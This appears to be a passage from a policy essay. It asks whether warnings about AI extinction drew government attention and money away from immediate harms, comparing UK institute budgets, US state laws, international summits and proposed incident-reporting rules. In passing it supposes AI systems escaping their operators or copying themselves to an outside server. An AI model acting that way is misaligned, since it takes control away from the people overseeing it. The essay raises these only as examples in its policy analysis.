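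This is stronger evidence of displacement than search figures, because it concerns one government, one year and largely one ministry. But it does not show that the equality regulator would otherwise have received the institute's money. Other regulators were much better equipped. Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and online safety, had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that the work had remained balanced although public rhetoric had changed.

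Most of the institute's budget also could not easily have gone to regulators' salaries. Of its £35.5 million for 2023–24, 86.6% was capital, meaning money for lasting assets such as computing equipment, which British departments generally cannot spend on pay. That left about £4.8 million for salaries and running costs, enough for about 60 people at £80,000 each. Moving even half of that £4.8 million would have more than doubled the central teams, so there was a real trade-off, but it involved far less than £400 million.

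The committee wanted attention to go to commercial opportunity as well as immediate harms. It asked the government for a "more positive vision" of what language models could do for the economy, and for more computing power and support for new companies. In its account, the focus on safety had drawn attention away from commercial opportunity at least as much as from fairness.

The committee thought existential risks were highly unlikely to materialise within ten years. Many of the insiders who spoke out in 2026 would dispute that forecast, but the committee's findings about staffing do not depend on it.

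An official also told the committee that the institute would study harm to society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. At the same time, the government gave it a team to work on other immediate harms from criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child abuse. The government cited national security and crime as reasons for the changes, rather than the risk of extinction.

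### California, and the summits after Bletchley

California's legislature handled the two kinds of risk in separate bills. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks but signed laws on fake content, including SB 942. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes SB 942 as requiring certain providers of generative AI to disclose that content comes from AI and to offer the public a tool for detecting such content. The law might help a voter recognise a fake video of a candidate, but it would not help stop a model from escaping its operators.

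A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on catastrophic risk. The deepfake laws came first, so the order of events does not suggest that talk of extinction kept California from acting on deepfakes. The legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and had room for both. It was more likely short of members and staff who understood AI well enough to draft them, and a list of laws does not show how those people divided their time.

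International summits moved in the other direction. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* had urged South Korea and France, the next hosts, to reserve time for problems that affect communities now. The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept safety on the agenda but added innovation and inclusion, and AI companies there promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 dropped "safety" from its title. Its final statement dealt largely with access to AI, jobs, market concentration and the environment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Dario Amodei called Paris a "missed opportunity", the phrase the open letter had used about Bletchley. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "impact" in its title and stressed development and access.

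Catastrophic risks may have pushed out immediate harms at Bletchley, but the reverse seems to have happened in Paris 15 months later, so neither kind of risk had a permanent hold on the agenda. Paris was also an occasion for announcing investments, so some of the time that safety lost went to economic opportunity rather than to the people who had signed the letter.

### State laws by subject

American states have passed far more laws on nearer problems than on catastrophe. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, mostly on topics such as deepfakes, chatbots and public agencies' use of AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) discusses two state laws from that year on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. *AI Watermarking* lists 43 bills on marking AI-made content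 alone, seven of which had become law by 2026.

Counting laws this way gives them all equal weight, even though a rule about labels on campaign advertisements might take a legislature an afternoon, while a law on the most powerful models can take two years and dozens of meetings with companies. The count does rule out the idea that concern about extinction stopped state legislators from making laws about immediate harms.

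SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". That wording includes no minimum number of victims, so the rule could cover a smaller accident. The RAISE Act requires similar plans, which must cover misuse and loss of control, and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Both laws apply to the developers of the largest models, so neither is likely to help a tenant rejected by a landlord's software.

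In state committees on AI, promised benefits seem to have drawn far more attention away from immediate harms than stories of doom did. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined the committees' work. They raised the familiar risks of privacy loss, misuse, overreliance and job losses, but discussed these in much less depth than expected benefits such as chatbots for public services, better medical diagnosis and personalised teaching. A critic who wants state governments to give more attention to job losses might do better to question the promised benefits than the stories of doom.

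### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

On 29 September 2026, after three weeks of extinction warnings, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

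These commitments concern how companies supervise their systems, which could help with both kinds of risk. But the auditors will find discrimination only if the standards require them to look for it.

The accord's title is misleading because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The firm also said that an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use the term. Even an agency memo about software that checks benefit claims may now contain it, so anyone who measures government attention by searching for the phrase will mistake a change in terminology for a sudden rise in concern about superintelligence.

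Britain's proposal is more openly about control. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office said would address human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The disclosure and independent checks could cover immediate harms if countries agree to report wrongful arrests as well as break-ins by AI agents.

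The proposal may also displace domestic regulation by delaying it. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. G20 negotiations could take years. If the bill would have given people new rights against automated decisions, they will wait longer for those rights while diplomats discuss human control. But governments also postpone bills because ministers disagree or companies object, and Britain had already gone without a general AI law for years before the compact existed.

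### Counting the money

Any comparison of spending on existential risk with spending on immediate harms depends on how one classifies work labelled "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that many people define the field, explicitly or implicitly, as work on catastrophic harm from future systems. Under that definition, all safety grants would count as spending on catastrophic risk. But *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed safety research and found a great deal of work on immediate, practical problems with current systems, including adversarial robustness (trying to keep a system reliable when someone feeds it misleading inputs) and interpretability (trying to explain how a model reaches its answers).

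Suppose a research council spends £10 million on safety: £4 million on robustness, £3 million on interpretability and £3 million on preventing loss of control. Counting everything labelled "safety" as existential risk funding gives £10 million for existential risk and nothing for immediate harms, while counting only the work on loss of control gives £3 million and £7 million. Both counts are correct under their own definitions, and the difference could easily be larger than any change that the extinction warnings caused. As with newspaper articles, it would be fairer to count shared projects under both headings.

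Quick comparisons of British funding can be misleading. The government gave about £400 million to the AI Safety Institute and £400,000 to its Fairness Innovation Challenge, but the first sum covers all the institute's work until the end of the decade, while the second paid for a single competition. The comparison also leaves out what Ofcom and the privacy regulator spend on AI, and the £54 million the government announced in June 2023 for "secure and trustworthy" AI research, a description that fits both kinds of risk.

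Most of the new British money in 2023 for reducing AI's risks seems to have gone to the dangers of the most advanced models. Sunak boasted that the first £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. This shift in funding matters because, according to the committee's evidence, regulators were understaffed. The American foundation grants show no such shift. Company budgets are harder to classify, because the same team may train a model to refuse requests for both deepfakes and pathogens.

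### Shared rules and real competition

Many of the rules that governments adopted or considered could help address both present harms and future loss of control. Incident reports would tell officials about small failures of control before large ones occurred, and would give investigators a record of people whom AI had already hurt. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for accredited auditing methods and for powers for the main regulators to inspect AI systems and demand information about them. At the time, regulators lacked the expertise for technical audits.

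How well an incident-reporting law covers both current harms and catastrophic risks depends on its reporting threshold. A law that covers only incidents with more than 50 deaths won't require companies to report a false arrest. If the threshold is too low, officials may receive 10,000 reports a year of rude chatbots and overlook the one that describes a model copying itself to an outside server. A workable law needs separate deadlines for the two kinds of risk and probably separate staff, so they compete for funding again.

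Competition can also arise within a single bill. If its sponsors combine a popular ban on sexual deepfakes with a disputed limit on training large models, opponents of the limit may defeat both. Separate bills avoid this but need two sets of hearings. California used separate bills in 2024, so the veto of one left the others intact.

The highest stakes may be in the United States Congress. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, only an act of Congress can generally override state AI laws, despite an executive order of December 2025 on the subject. If Congress adopted strict national tests for catastrophic risk in exchange for cancelling the states' own AI laws, a person in California might be safer from a runaway model but lose the right to know that a video is fake. Congress could also do the reverse and replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with national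 rules to protect children. In either case people would lose one kind of protection in exchange for another, and surveys of public worry would not show the loss.
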